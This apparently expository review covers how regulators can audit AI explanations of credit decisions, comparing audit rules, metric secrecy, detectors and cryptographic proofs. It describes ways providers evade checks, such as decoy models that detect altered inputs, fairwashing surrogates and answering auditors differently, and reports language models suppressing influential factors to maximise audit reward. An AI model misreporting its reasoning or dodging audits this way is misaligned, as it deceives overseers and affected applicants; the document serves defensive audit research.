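| Influence of every factor | Floor needed, 3 replacements | Floor needed, 10 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 2% |
| 1.0 | any above 0 | any above 0 |

Weak influences need the largest floor because omitting one causes only a small error, and the noise is large relative to that error. More replacements reduce the noise, but each one requires another run of the model.

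### The simulated provider and its data

The data came from five language models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. Each model answered 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, which covered social bias, school mathematics, multi-step reading and common sense. Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of every factor with three replacements, then calculated what a provider would report to maximise its expected score.

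| Audit rule | Factors suppressed | Factors inflated | Factors reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| Proportional with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Report-independent | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 63.1 per cent of reports that were truthful under proportional auditing, shown in the first row, were apparently all zeros for factors that had no influence, which means the provider suppressed every factor that mattered. This inference rests on the results with the bonus, which led the provider to inflate factors without influence. Those also made up 63.1 per cent.

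The result did not depend on using the Brier score. On a sample of 600 cases, proportional auditing led to the suppression of 39.7 per cent of factors with either the Brier score or a logarithmic score, and 26.1 per cent with a third proper score. The 10 per cent floor restored truthful reporting for 98.4 per cent with all three scores.

However, the incentive to suppress may have been weak in much of these data, as the paper's own hiring example shows. A model chooses between two candidates who differ in race, gender, age, punctuality and experience, and the five factors that might explain its choice have influences of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. There is no noise when every influence is 0 or 1, so under proportional auditing a truthful report scores exactly 0, the same as suppressing everything. The provider therefore has no reason to prefer either, although Zhang and colleagues write that a rational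 provider would suppress everything. Even a tiny floor would make the truthful report the better choice.

Most of the influential factors probably changed the answer every time they were replaced. In the common-sense questions, a replacement deletes one fact. The models ran on a setting meant to give the same answer to the same input, so deleting the same fact three times should give the same result each time. The published totals suggest the same for the whole dataset. Suppression lowered the simulated provider's accuracy by 1.93 points per case, and each case had roughly two influential factors. That implies an average squared influence of about 0.9, so most of those factors must have changed the answer every time.

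This would explain why a 10 per cent floor worked so well. It also means that much of the 36.9 per cent may reflect how the simulation broke ties rather than a real gain from suppression. A bank's data could easily be different, since only some replacement postal codes would reverse a refusal.

### Leaving out one factor

The theorem behind the floor compares truth only with total silence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that truth also beat the partial distortions they simulated once the floor reached 10 per cent. With other influences it may not. Suppose debt has an influence of 1 and postal code 0.5, again with one check and three replacements. The paper's formulas give these expected scores:

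| What the bank reports | No floor | 10% floor | 25% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt 1, postal code 0.5 (the truth) | −0.028 | −0.029 | −0.031 |
| Debt 1, postal code 0 | 0 | −0.017 | −0.042 |
| Nothing | 0 | −0.067 | −0.167 |

With a 10 per cent floor, the bank does better by telling the truth than by saying nothing, and better still by naming debt and omitting the postal code. Debt is safe to name because a check on it has no noise. Omitting the postal code stops benefiting the bank when the floor exceeds about 18 per cent. Even with a floor of 25 per cent, the bank would gain very slightly by reporting 0.46 for the postal code instead of 0.5.

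Research on decision markets, where forecasts help an organisation choose between actions, suggests a more complete remedy. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a rule that divides each score by the probability of the action that led to it. In an explanation audit, the auditor would divide each checked factor's score by the probability of checking that factor. Less likely checks would then count for more, and the expected total would be the same as if the auditor had checked everything.

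With a 10 per cent floor, an omitted postal code has a 5 per cent chance of a check, so the auditor would multiply its score by 20. A truthful report would score −0.083 on average, and one that omitted the postal code would score −0.333. This weighting would deter any false report as long as every factor had some chance of a check, so the auditor would still need a floor. However, penalties would vary a great deal. A bank that omitted the postal code would usually lose nothing, but would lose 6.67 on average when the auditor checked that factor. A legal limit on fines could remove the deterrent. Zhang and colleagues discuss decision markets as related work but do not test this remedy.

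### When checks can safely follow the report

In several older models, the auditor does better by letting the report influence what it checks. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who wants a request accepted and a listener who can verify only one of two facts. In one example, each fact is a number between 0 and 1, and the request deserves acceptance if the two add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker makes the wrong decision at least a quarter of the time. If the listener asks the speaker to point to a number that is at least two-thirds and verifies it, the error rate falls to one-sixth.

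Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, show how proportional checking can remove the gain from lying. A job candidate has a skill of 0.6 in maths and 0.3 in coding, and wants the employer to believe that the total is high. The employer asks what share of the total is maths, tests maths with that probability and coding otherwise, and works out the untested skill from the test result and the stated share. The true share is two-thirds. If the candidate claims one-half, the employer is equally likely to test either skill, and infers a total of 1.2 after a maths test or 0.6 after a coding test. The average is 0.9, the true total, so the candidate gains nothing on average by lying. This result depends on tests that measure each skill exactly.

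The candidate also benefits from showing skill in a test, whereas a check in Zhang and colleagues' basic game can only take points from the provider. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, likewise reward students only when a teaching assistant checks their grading and agrees with it, so a student who avoids checks earns nothing. They prove that letting the chance of a check depend on the reported grade reduces the assistant's work, and that honest grading can still be each student's best choice.

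Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, designed a rule that works with noisy checks. They had in mind students who report their own exam scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The examiner retests each student with a probability equal to the score claimed. A student who escapes the retest gets the claimed score plus 0.25, and a retested student gets twice the new result minus 0.75. The expected grade is:

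expected grade = 0.25 + 2 × true score × claimed score − (claimed score)²

This is highest when the claim is true. For the bank's two factors, each with an influence of 0.5, the rule would give a truthful bank 0.5 per factor and a silent bank 0.25. The auditor would still make one check on average if the bank told the truth. The rule succeeds where proportional auditing fails because the bank also earns points for unchecked claims. But it does not cap the number of checks, so a bank that claimed an influence of 1 for every factor would force the auditor to check them all.

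### What the language models did

Zhang and colleagues also gave the five language models a menu of possible reports, including one that was truthful, one that suppressed every factor and one that inflated every factor. They told each model which audit policy applied and asked it to maximise its expected reward. When the menu showed the expected reward for each option, the models switched reports almost deterministically with the audit policy, usually choosing suppression under proportional auditing and truth under report-independent auditing.

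This result shows little about strategy, because the prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown. In the other condition, they received only a description of the policy and had to work out the best option themselves. They adapted much less and chose the truthful report much less often. The description of proportional auditing even included the loophole, which was that the verifier would essentially never check a factor rated 0.

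This comes closest to an experiment that varies what a provider knows about an audit. Every model knew the policy, and the comparison is between those that also knew the payoffs and those that didn't. A bank with the auditor's formula could calculate the payoffs itself, so it would be closer to the models that saw them.

In another test, the models played repeated rounds and saw their cumulative scores. Proportional auditing led to more suppression and less accurate reports. The gap appeared early and persisted over 20 rounds for the two strongest models. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence about the direction of the effect but do not claim the models had settled on an optimal strategy.

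Some explanations were wrong even when there was no incentive to deceive. One question described a job interview in which Helen did badly on a maths problem and John did well, then asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose John. Changing the gender, the qualifications or the wording of the question changed its answer. Yet it had reported an influence of 0 for both gender and qualifications, so proportional auditing would never have checked either factor.

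The auditor would rarely have caught the error with a small floor either. With five factors and one check, a 10 per cent floor gives each factor only a 2 per cent chance of being checked regardless of the report. (The paper's discussion of its hiring example implies a 10 per cent chance for each factor, but its formula divides the floor among the factors.) A floor can deter a provider that calculates its expected score, but it would seldom correct one that misunderstands its own model.

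### Factors that act together, and who lists them

The test changes one factor at a time, so it misses factors that act together. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who fails its standard for either income or postal code, and an applicant fails both. Replacing either factor alone leaves the refusal in place because the applicant still fails on the other. Each factor has a measured influence of 0, so the bank could deny both reasons in its letter and still get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect such interactions. Testing every combination would be impractical, since ten factors have 1,024 combinations.

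The game also assumes that the provider can choose only what it reports. But a bank could change the measured influence itself by adding a detector for altered files, as in the experiments on perturbation tests, and no audit rule in the paper would prevent this.

Finally, the audit's result can depend on how the application is divided into factors. When Zhang and colleagues merged the five factors in the social-bias questions into three groups and then two, the average score for the models' honest reports rose from 0.709 to 0.719 and then 0.794, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A bank that wrote its own list of factors could combine debt and postal code into "financial and personal circumstances" and truthfully report that this factor had an influence of 1. To prevent this, the auditor would need to write the list and make postal code a separate item.

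## Whether auditors should disclose their metrics in advance

Most of the gaming described so far depends on a provider knowing how the auditor will score its explanations, so an auditor might keep its metrics secret. Economists have studied the same choice for speed traps, examinations and bank stress tests. In their models, whether secrecy works or backfires depends on the conditions.

### Speed traps and examinations

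*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares examinations with police patrols. Drivers slow down on the roads that police announce they will patrol and speed everywhere else. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers on any road weigh the gain from speeding against the chance of a fine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver gains $10 by speeding on a mile of road and pays $30 if a patrol is there. If the police can cover two miles out of ten and say which, the driver obeys the limit on those two. If they say nothing, the expected fine is 0.2 × $30 = $6 a mile, so the driver speeds on all ten. With patrols on four miles, the expected fine rises to $12. Secrecy then makes the driver obey on all ten miles, while an announcement would achieve only four. Secrecy therefore produces more compliance when:

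chance of a check × penalty > cost of complying

Lazear reaches a similar conclusion about schools. Students who find learning difficult need concentrated incentives, so the school should tell them exactly what the test will cover. Students who learn more easily will study more of the subject if the school doesn't tell them.

If a supervisor has few staff and can impose only low penalties, the threat of a surprise test may not improve any of a bank's explanations. Suppose it can test the explanations for only two of the bank's ten loan products. Announcing which two it will test could improve those two.

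A student who is told which chapter an exam will cover at least learns that chapter, but a bank that knows the metric might raise its score without changing the explanation, using a wrapper like the one Hsia and colleagues built. Announcing a test is more useful when the provider can pass only by doing what the auditor wants, as with the summary in Blattner and colleagues' game.

### Two metrics and a coin toss

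*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how US law schools responded to a published ranking formula. Some cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures.

Ederer and colleagues model an agent with two tasks, one of which it finds easier. Only the agent knows which one, and the principal wants both done. They prove that if the principal announces a fixed rate of pay for each task, no such contract, or menu of contracts, can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

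One alternative is for the principal to announce two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and choose between them by coin toss. The agent has to choose how to divide its effort without knowing the result. If it dislikes risk, it divides its effort more evenly so that its pay depends less on the toss.

This example applies their formulas to a bank, using invented numbers. The auditor can use a deletion test or a prediction test, which measures how well an outsider who has read a letter predicts the model's decision on another applicant. The bank does *a* units of work on the deletion score and *b* units on the prediction score, at a total cost of ½(a + 1.25b)². Each unit adds one point on average, so the prediction score costs a quarter more to raise than the deletion score, though the auditor does not know this.

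| Audit | Reward per point | Work on deletion score | Work on prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test announced | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Both tests announced, equal weight | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Coin toss, very cautious bank | 9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Coin toss, mildly cautious bank | 9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Coin toss, bank indifferent to risk | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

Under the coin toss, the auditor rewards only the score it draws, so it needs a higher rate to get a similar total effort. A cautious bank divides its work so that:

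a − b = ln(1.25) ÷ (9 × r)

Here r measures how much the bank dislikes risk. The very cautious bank (r = 0.1) would pay about 1.2 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 5, and the mildly cautious one (r = 0.02) would pay 0.25.

The higher rate also magnifies the effect of measurement error. If the errors in each score have a standard deviation of 0.5, the very cautious bank would pay 0.20 to avoid the risk when the auditor announces the deletion test, and 1.07 under the coin toss. In the original model, the principal must compensate the agent for this risk. A supervisor does not normally pay the banks it supervises, so the bank would bear the cost or pass it on to borrowers.

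The last row of the table may be the most realistic for a large bank, which could treat one audit as a small gamble and work only on the score that is cheaper to raise. Announcing would also be better if the auditor knew which score that was. It could then offer 4 for each deletion point and 5 for each prediction point, and the bank would have no reason to avoid the more expensive score. The coin toss has the clearest advantage when the two costs are close, or when the bank is very cautious and the scores contain little error.

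Ederer and colleagues also restrict the principal to simple pay formulas. They acknowledge that a more complicated announced formula could achieve the same result at a lower cost, but it would be hard to describe and understand. In one variant of their model, the principal chooses between two formulas after seeing both of the agent's results. It saves money by choosing the formula that gives more weight to the lower result, so agents balance their efforts even more. An auditor that can run both tests could get much the same effect by publishing a rule that only the lower score counts.

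Balancing effort across both tests is useful only if letters that do well on both are more likely to be faithful. Two tests with the same weakness could reward the same change in the model, as may have happened with Sun and colleagues' merged language model. An auditor would do better to combine tests with different weaknesses.

### How a hidden rule can mislead its owner

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a lender that hides its approval rule from applicants who are trying to meet it. This lender sets the rule, so it corresponds to the auditor in an explanation audit. It expects applicants to improve their files artificially and makes its rule stricter to compensate. The applicants have to infer the rule from decisions about other people. Ghalme and colleagues define the cost of hiding it as:

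price of opacity = lender's error rate when applicants guess the rule − its error rate when they know it

For example, suppose that applicants with a score of 50 or more are creditworthy, and that anyone can add up to 10 points by tidying up their accounts before applying. The lender sets its cut-off at 60. If everyone knows this, applicants at 50 or above raise their scores to 60, and the lender approves all the creditworthy applicants and no others. If they believe the cut-off is 58, they raise their scores no higher than 58, and the lender refuses every creditworthy applicant who started between 50 and 60. If they believe it is 62, the lender refuses only those who started between 50 and 52, who don't try to raise their scores because they think they can't reach the cut-off.

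Ghalme and colleagues simulated the effect of hiding a lender's decision rule from applicants, using about 20,000 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Hiding the rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant could learn from only a few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when each could learn from 4,096.

Secrecy does not always hurt the lender, since applicants' wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the lender's mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must hurt when the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the lender's error rate under an open rule. The lender could avoid this harm if it knew how applicants would guess and designed its rule accordingly.

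People who cannot see the current rule may also respond to older versions of it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who respond to a weighted average of past rules. In one case, hiding the rule multiplies the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where a higher γ gives older rules more weight. With γ at 0.9, the factor is 10. The bound is for the worst case, so actual error rates could rise much less.

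An explanation auditor could make the same mistake as the lender by setting a high pass mark for comprehensiveness because it expects banks to tune their letters. An honest bank that had tuned its letters for another metric, or not at all, would then fail.

### Why a bank needs to know the metric

Picard and colleagues used a linear example to show that two tests can favour different rankings that are both correct. A bank that does not know which test to expect could therefore fail with a ranking that correctly answers a different question from the auditor's.

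Secrecy would also let the auditor choose its settings after seeing the results, much as Wickstrøm and colleagues showed a provider could. An auditor that wanted a bank to fail could try several versions of a metric and report the worst score. To contest the result, the bank would need the metric and its settings so it could repeat the calculation, and a court would need them too. The auditor could publish the metric afterwards, but the bank would then know it for the next audit.

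A secret metric may not stay secret. Ghalme and colleagues cite the abundance of online advice on improving US credit scores, and a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. A faithfulness metric could be easier to identify because only a limited number are in common use. A bank that received numerical scores for several letters could calculate the standard metrics on the same letters and look for a match. Reporting only a pass or fail would slow this down, but large banks would still learn faster than small ones because they would have more audited letters.

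US regulators have faced a similar choice over stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes Daniel Tarullo, who argued in 2016, while a Federal Reserve governor, that full disclosure would let banks game the test. They could choose assets that did well in the Fed's model while taking risks that it captured poorly. Banks complained about the secrecy. The article describes rules under which the Fed would reveal more about certain equations and show how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but would not release the models in full. An explanation auditor could similarly publish sample letters with their scores.

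Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, find that revealing the regulator's model leads to gaming, but hiding it can make banks avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier, although some disclosure may still be the better policy. Similarly, a bank that feared a secret explanation test might replace an accurate model with a cruder one that seemed easier to explain.

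Disclosure can also make a test harder to update. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* describes the tests that a US agency ran on the government-sponsored mortgage companies before the 2008 financial crisis. The law required the agency to publish its model, and the tests never revealed the companies' huge shortage of capital. The article quotes researchers who suggest that the publication requirement may be one reason the agency's approach stayed static.

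### Keeping the test cases or the draw secret

An auditor can publish its metric and still hide which cases it will test. To show why hiding them matters, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its Ad Library for scam advertisements. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, according to the report. This is field evidence of a company preparing for an outside check, although the check did not concern explanations.

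Godinot and colleagues designed a method for fairness audits in which the public metric is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The provider and auditor agree on a large pool of cases, and the provider commits to its model's answer for each one. The auditor then looks up a random sample of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides which entries someone has read. Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will see, it cannot falsify only those.

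The sample also includes a few canaries, which are cases where the auditor already knows the model's real answer, for example from using the service as an ordinary customer. The audit exposes the provider if it has falsified any of them:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × share of answers falsified)^(number of canaries)

Here q is the chance that the provider cannot recognise a canary. Suppose the groups are equal in size, q is 0.8, the auditor has five canaries and the provider needs to hide a gap of 10 percentage points. If the provider knows the 400 test cases, it has to falsify 20 answers, which gives an 18 per cent chance of detection. If the auditor instead draws the 400 from a pool of 2,000, the paper's formula gives 310 falsified answers and a 48 per cent chance of detection.

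The second figure is probably too high, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass 95 per cent of the time, and the provider might need fewer. If about half of each group receives favourable decisions, a normal approximation gives roughly 174 changes and a 30 per cent chance of detection. Godinot and colleagues report that hiding the cases often roughly doubled the chance of detection across three datasets, but they calculated those results from the same formulas. Detection remained very unlikely in a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8 per cent of the pool, even with 50 canaries.

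Hiding the cases in an explanation audit would stop a bank from improving only the letters it expected the supervisor to read, but the bank could still use a wrapper that reacts to missing words in any file.

The auditor could also keep one metric unpublished and use it as a check. This would give only partial protection, because training on the published metrics could also raise the score on the hidden one, as Sun and colleagues' results suggest. No published experiment appears to have tested a hidden or randomly drawn faithfulness metric against a provider trying to game it.

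A random draw needs less secrecy. The auditor could publish every metric it might use, along with each one's settings, pass mark and probability of being chosen. Once the bank had submitted its letters and fixed its model, the auditor could use a public lottery number to choose the metric and letters for the test. The bank would know what it had to do to comply, and anyone with access to the letters and the model could repeat the test later. The floor that Zhang and colleagues recommend, under which the auditor checks some factors regardless of what the provider reports, can work the same way.

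The bank could still prepare for everything on the list. If every metric deleted words or fields, one detector could recognise them all, and the draw would make no difference. The list should therefore include tests that use ordinary files, such as a prediction test on real applicants.

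## Tests of detection, cryptographic proof and direct access

An auditor could also look for signs that the bank's model detects when it is being tested, demand proof that the bank computed its explanations as promised, or ignore the explanations and test the decisions. None of these safeguards relies on the bank's good faith, but each depends on other assumptions.

### Detecting a model that reacts to altered inputs

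Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, built a detector for an attack in which a provider hides a biased model from LIME and SHAP by sending altered records to a harmless decoy. The auditor needs only the system's decisions and real records that the provider probably did not use in training.

The method assumes that similar people usually get the same decision. For each record, the auditor finds the most similar real records and calculates:

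score = distance to neighbours with the opposite decision ÷ (distance to neighbours with the same decision + distance to neighbours with the opposite decision)

Suppose a refused applicant is typically at a distance of 1 from refused neighbours and 3 from approved ones, which gives a score of 3/4 = 0.75. If the system approves a slightly altered copy of the same file, the two distances swap and the score falls to 0.25. The auditor scores many real records and many altered copies. If the copies score much lower, the system is probably deciding them by a different rule.

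The table shows the size of this difference, measured as the area between the two distributions of scores. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a decoy that used one harmless feature and the second is for a decoy that used two.

| Dataset | LIME, no attack | LIME, attack | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
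| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

Carmichael and Scheirer report that the detector found every attack without a false alarm, provided the alarm threshold was between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. With LIME, a threshold of 0.10 would have flagged the honest COMPAS model, and one of 0.15 would have missed both attacks on Communities and Crime. The auditor chooses how to alter the records, so it should use SHAP's method, which works with a wider range of thresholds. Even then, three honest models are too few to estimate how often the detector would wrongly flag a bank's model.

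A second procedure is meant to recover the true explanation by discarding altered copies with suspiciously low scores and drawing new ones until LIME or SHAP has enough. On COMPAS, this returned race to the top of the explanations. Slack and colleagues had already found that their attack failed when the provider's classifier could not tell altered copies from real records, so more realistic copies help the auditor.

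The detector assumes that the provider doesn't know when it is being audited. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest spacing out the queries to avoid suspicion, which would be difficult in an announced inspection. They did not study providers that use the attack only occasionally, and they cite earlier work suggesting that infrequent manipulation is hard to detect.

The experiments used the original attack, which nobody had adapted to evade the detector. A bank that knew the method could make its decoy agree more often with the decisions on neighbouring real files. That would raise the scores of the altered copies but also reproduce some of the bias the decoy was meant to hide. It is unknown how much bias a bank could still hide this way.

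### Detecting a surrogate that hides unfairness

Fairwashing relies on a proxy model, or surrogate, such as a decision tree, which the bank uses to explain its real model. It doesn't require the real model to react to altered inputs. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) asked whether an auditor can tell a deceptive surrogate from an honest simplification.

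They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' approval rates. An honest surrogate will usually understate this gap because it makes mistakes. If its mistakes are equally common in both groups, the amount it hides is:

hidden gap = true gap × (1 + share of refusals it turns into approvals − share of approvals it reproduces)

In the invented example below, the honest surrogate reproduces 90 per cent of approvals and turns 10 per cent of refusals into approvals in both groups. It therefore understates the 20-point gap in approval rates between the groups by 0.20 × (1 + 0.10 − 0.90) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The deceptive surrogate makes different mistakes in each group so that their approval rates are equal.

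| Model | Approvals, group A | Approvals, group B | Gap | Agreement with the bank's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's model | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100% |
| Honest surrogate | 58% | 42% | 16 points | 90% |
| Deceptive surrogate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 86% |

The two surrogates agree with the bank's model almost equally often, and both show a smaller gap than the real one, so the auditor has to look at how their mistakes are distributed across groups. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues propose a method called FRAUD-Detect, which calculates the surrogate's error rates for each group and compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. A divergence above a threshold counts as fairwashing.

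In their experiments, the divergence rose as surrogates hid more unfairness. For a decision tree that imitated a random forest on COMPAS data, halving the tree's gap quadrupled the divergence.

They also tested a provider that knew the detector and looked for the fairest-looking surrogate that could pass it. One COMPAS model had a true gap of 0.214. With the threshold at 0.2, the provider found a surrogate with no gap that still passed. With the threshold at 0.1, the smallest gap it could achieve was 0.107, so it could hide only half of the unfairness. They claim in the introduction that a provider evading the detector is always left with a gap of more than 10 per cent, which is not true at the looser threshold. With a stricter threshold, providers can hide less, but the detector wrongly flags more honest providers because their surrogates rarely make exactly equal mistakes in both groups.

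Testing the surrogate on new cases may not expose it either. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) showed that a surrogate built to rationalise one set of decisions can also rationalise later ones, and can even transfer to a different model. They concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

To use FRAUD-Detect, an auditor needs each person's group, the bank's true decisions and a surrogate to query. A bank that sends separate letters supplies no surrogate, so a supervisor could not apply the method to the letters directly.

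### Proving how the bank computed an explanation

Cryptography can prevent some kinds of cheating instead of detecting them afterward. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In an explanation audit, the bank could use one to prove that running LIME on its secret model gives the explanation in the letter.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *ExpProof*. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights. Nobody can read the weights from the commitment, and the bank cannot change them later without detection. The model's architecture is public, and the settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment. For each applicant, the bank then sends the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.

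The system also prevents the bank from rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient result. LIME's altered copies depend on random numbers. The bank commits to one secret number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and the sum of the two determines the copies, so neither side can choose them.

Proving every step of LIME would be slow, so the bank solves LIME's fitting problem outside the proof and proves only that its solution is close enough to the best possible one.

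Yadav and colleagues tested neural networks and random forests on three datasets, including German Credit, using a server with 64 processors. The table gives averages for the neural networks. BorderLIME is a variant of LIME that first looks for a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This helps when everyone similar to the applicant was also refused, since ordinary LIME then has no difference to explain.

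| Cost per explanation | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the bank to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time for the applicant to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Across all the versions of ordinary LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 KB. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 refusal letters would take one such server about eight days. However, the networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units and fewer than a thousand weights, and the forests had only five or six trees. The paper gives no times or proof sizes for a model as big as a large lender might use.

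A valid proof shows that the bank followed the stated procedure, but not that the procedure was a good one. For example, the bank could have privately tried 20 neighbourhood widths for LIME before committing to the one that ranked the postal code lowest. It would then calculate every explanation correctly with that width, and every proof would pass.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could also commit to a model trained to make biased decisions while producing innocuous explanations, and that their system would not prevent this. A separate detector for altered inputs might be visible in the public architecture, but a network could learn the same behaviour in its weights. They suggest that the provider would also have to prove how it trained the model, and other researchers have studied such proofs.

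Even with such a proof, someone would still have to decide which training procedures are acceptable. Godinot and colleagues describe related work that uses fairness as the criterion, with zero-knowledge proofs that a decision tree was trained to meet it. They note that such cryptographic approaches usually need the provider's active cooperation and may require a lot of computing. A regulator could make that cooperation a condition of using the model.

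### What an auditor can learn by testing explanations

Bordt and colleagues question whether auditors should spend effort on explanations at all. They consider two levels of access. At the lower level, an examiner can submit the details of any hypothetical applicant and receive the decision and its explanation. At the higher level, the examiner also sees the source code and training data.

With the lower level of access, the examiner can check whether explanations are consistent with decisions. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who would have been approved with either less debt or a different postal code. The bank's letter gives debt as the reason. The examiner lowers the debt, sees the decision change and concludes that the letter is consistent with the model. A letter giving the postal code as the reason would have passed the same check, so the check cannot establish which reason the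 bank should have given.

Source code would also show whether the bank had implemented its explanation method properly, but Bordt and colleagues think it would not show whether the bank had chosen the correct method.

Even consistency can be hard to check if the auditor has only a collection of letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that the number of queries needed can be extremely large, particularly when the data have many fields. The more local the explanations are, the harder they are to check. In an invented case, each letter claims to hold only for applicants within a range that covers 20 per cent of the values on each of ten independent fields. If values are evenly spread, about one applicant in ten million falls within a given letter's range. Even with a million letters, an auditor would usually find no second applicant to compare for a given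 letter. The justifications in the COMPAS simulation were easier to check because each cited only two or three characteristics and so applied to many defendants.

### Testing the decisions

According to Bordt and colleagues, an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and look for problems in the decisions. For example, a supervisor could resubmit 1,000 refused applications with each postal code changed to one from another area. If 120 refusals became approvals, the supervisor would have direct evidence that location affects about 12 per cent of refusals, regardless of the reasons given in the refusal letters. The supervisor could also compare approval rates between groups on a set of applicants it chose itself.

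Some of these tests resemble the explanation methods that Bordt and colleagues criticise, since replacing a postal code is a perturbation test. They argue that the important difference is who designs and runs the test. A supervisor, unlike a bank, has an interest in choosing a method that reveals discrimination.

Their argument is convincing for questions about the whole system, such as whether a bank discriminates by location. They do not claim that queries can settle every legal question, and they call for more research on what an examiner can learn from them. Where the law requires accurate reasons, as US credit rules do, a supervisor also has to check the reasons themselves, because a bank could treat all groups alike and still send letters that give false reasons.

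Popoola and Sheppard raise a different objection, that equal decisions can conceal unequal reasoning. In their example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in their protected group, but it penalises debt more heavily for one of them. Comparing the two decisions would not reveal this. An auditor could still find the difference without an explanation, by raising both applicants' debts step by step until the model refused one of them.

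Direct tests can still be gamed by a model that can distinguish test applications from real ones. Replacing the postal code looks more natural than leaving the field blank, but the new combination of postal code, income and rent may still be unusual. Comparing real applicants avoids this problem but makes it harder to separate the effect of location from the effects of other differences between them.

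### What an explanation can still add

An honest explanation can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose the auditor wants to know how much debt an applicant could have had and still been approved, to the nearest $1,000 in a range of $64,000. The auditor can find the limit in six queries by halving the range each time. If the bank's letter states the limit, the auditor can confirm it with two queries, one just below the limit and one just above.

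*XAudit* (2022) studied this benefit in theory and in experiments. In the worst case, explanations may help very little, depending on the kind of model and explanation. In the average case, every type of explanation tested significantly reduced the number of queries. The paper leaves approximate or incorrect explanations to future research, but an auditor should expect such explanations from a provider with something to hide. Supervisors who let the letters guide their queries would therefore still need a minimum set of checks on factors the letters leave out.

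An incomplete explanation can still be useful to a refused applicant. If the bank's letter cites $30,000 of debt, an applicant who owes $3,000 can correct the record, which a study of the bank's overall approval rates would not let them do. If the bank promises in the letter to approve the applicant once their debt falls below $10,000, the applicant can hold the bank to that promise.

These uses depend on statements that someone can check. A stated debt figure or approval limit can be shown to be wrong, but "Your level of debt was an important factor" is almost impossible to disprove. Bordt and colleagues point out that false explanations do not help people contest a decision or do better next time, so a specific claim is valuable only if somebody can test it and has the power to act on the result.

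### Models altered for the duration of an audit

Direct tests assume that the auditor is testing the model that customers face. A bank could instead answer the supervisor's queries differently and leave its real decisions unchanged. Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers it would need to change:

minimum number of changed answers = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group in the audit

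With 400 cases split equally between two groups, changing two answers can hide a gap that is one percentage point over the limit. An unequal split makes larger gaps easier to hide. If the smaller group has only 40 cases, hiding an excess of 10 points takes four changes instead of 20.

Systems also change during studies even when there is no proof that anyone intended to deceive. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. A researcher in that position may report accurate results about a system that most users no longer see.

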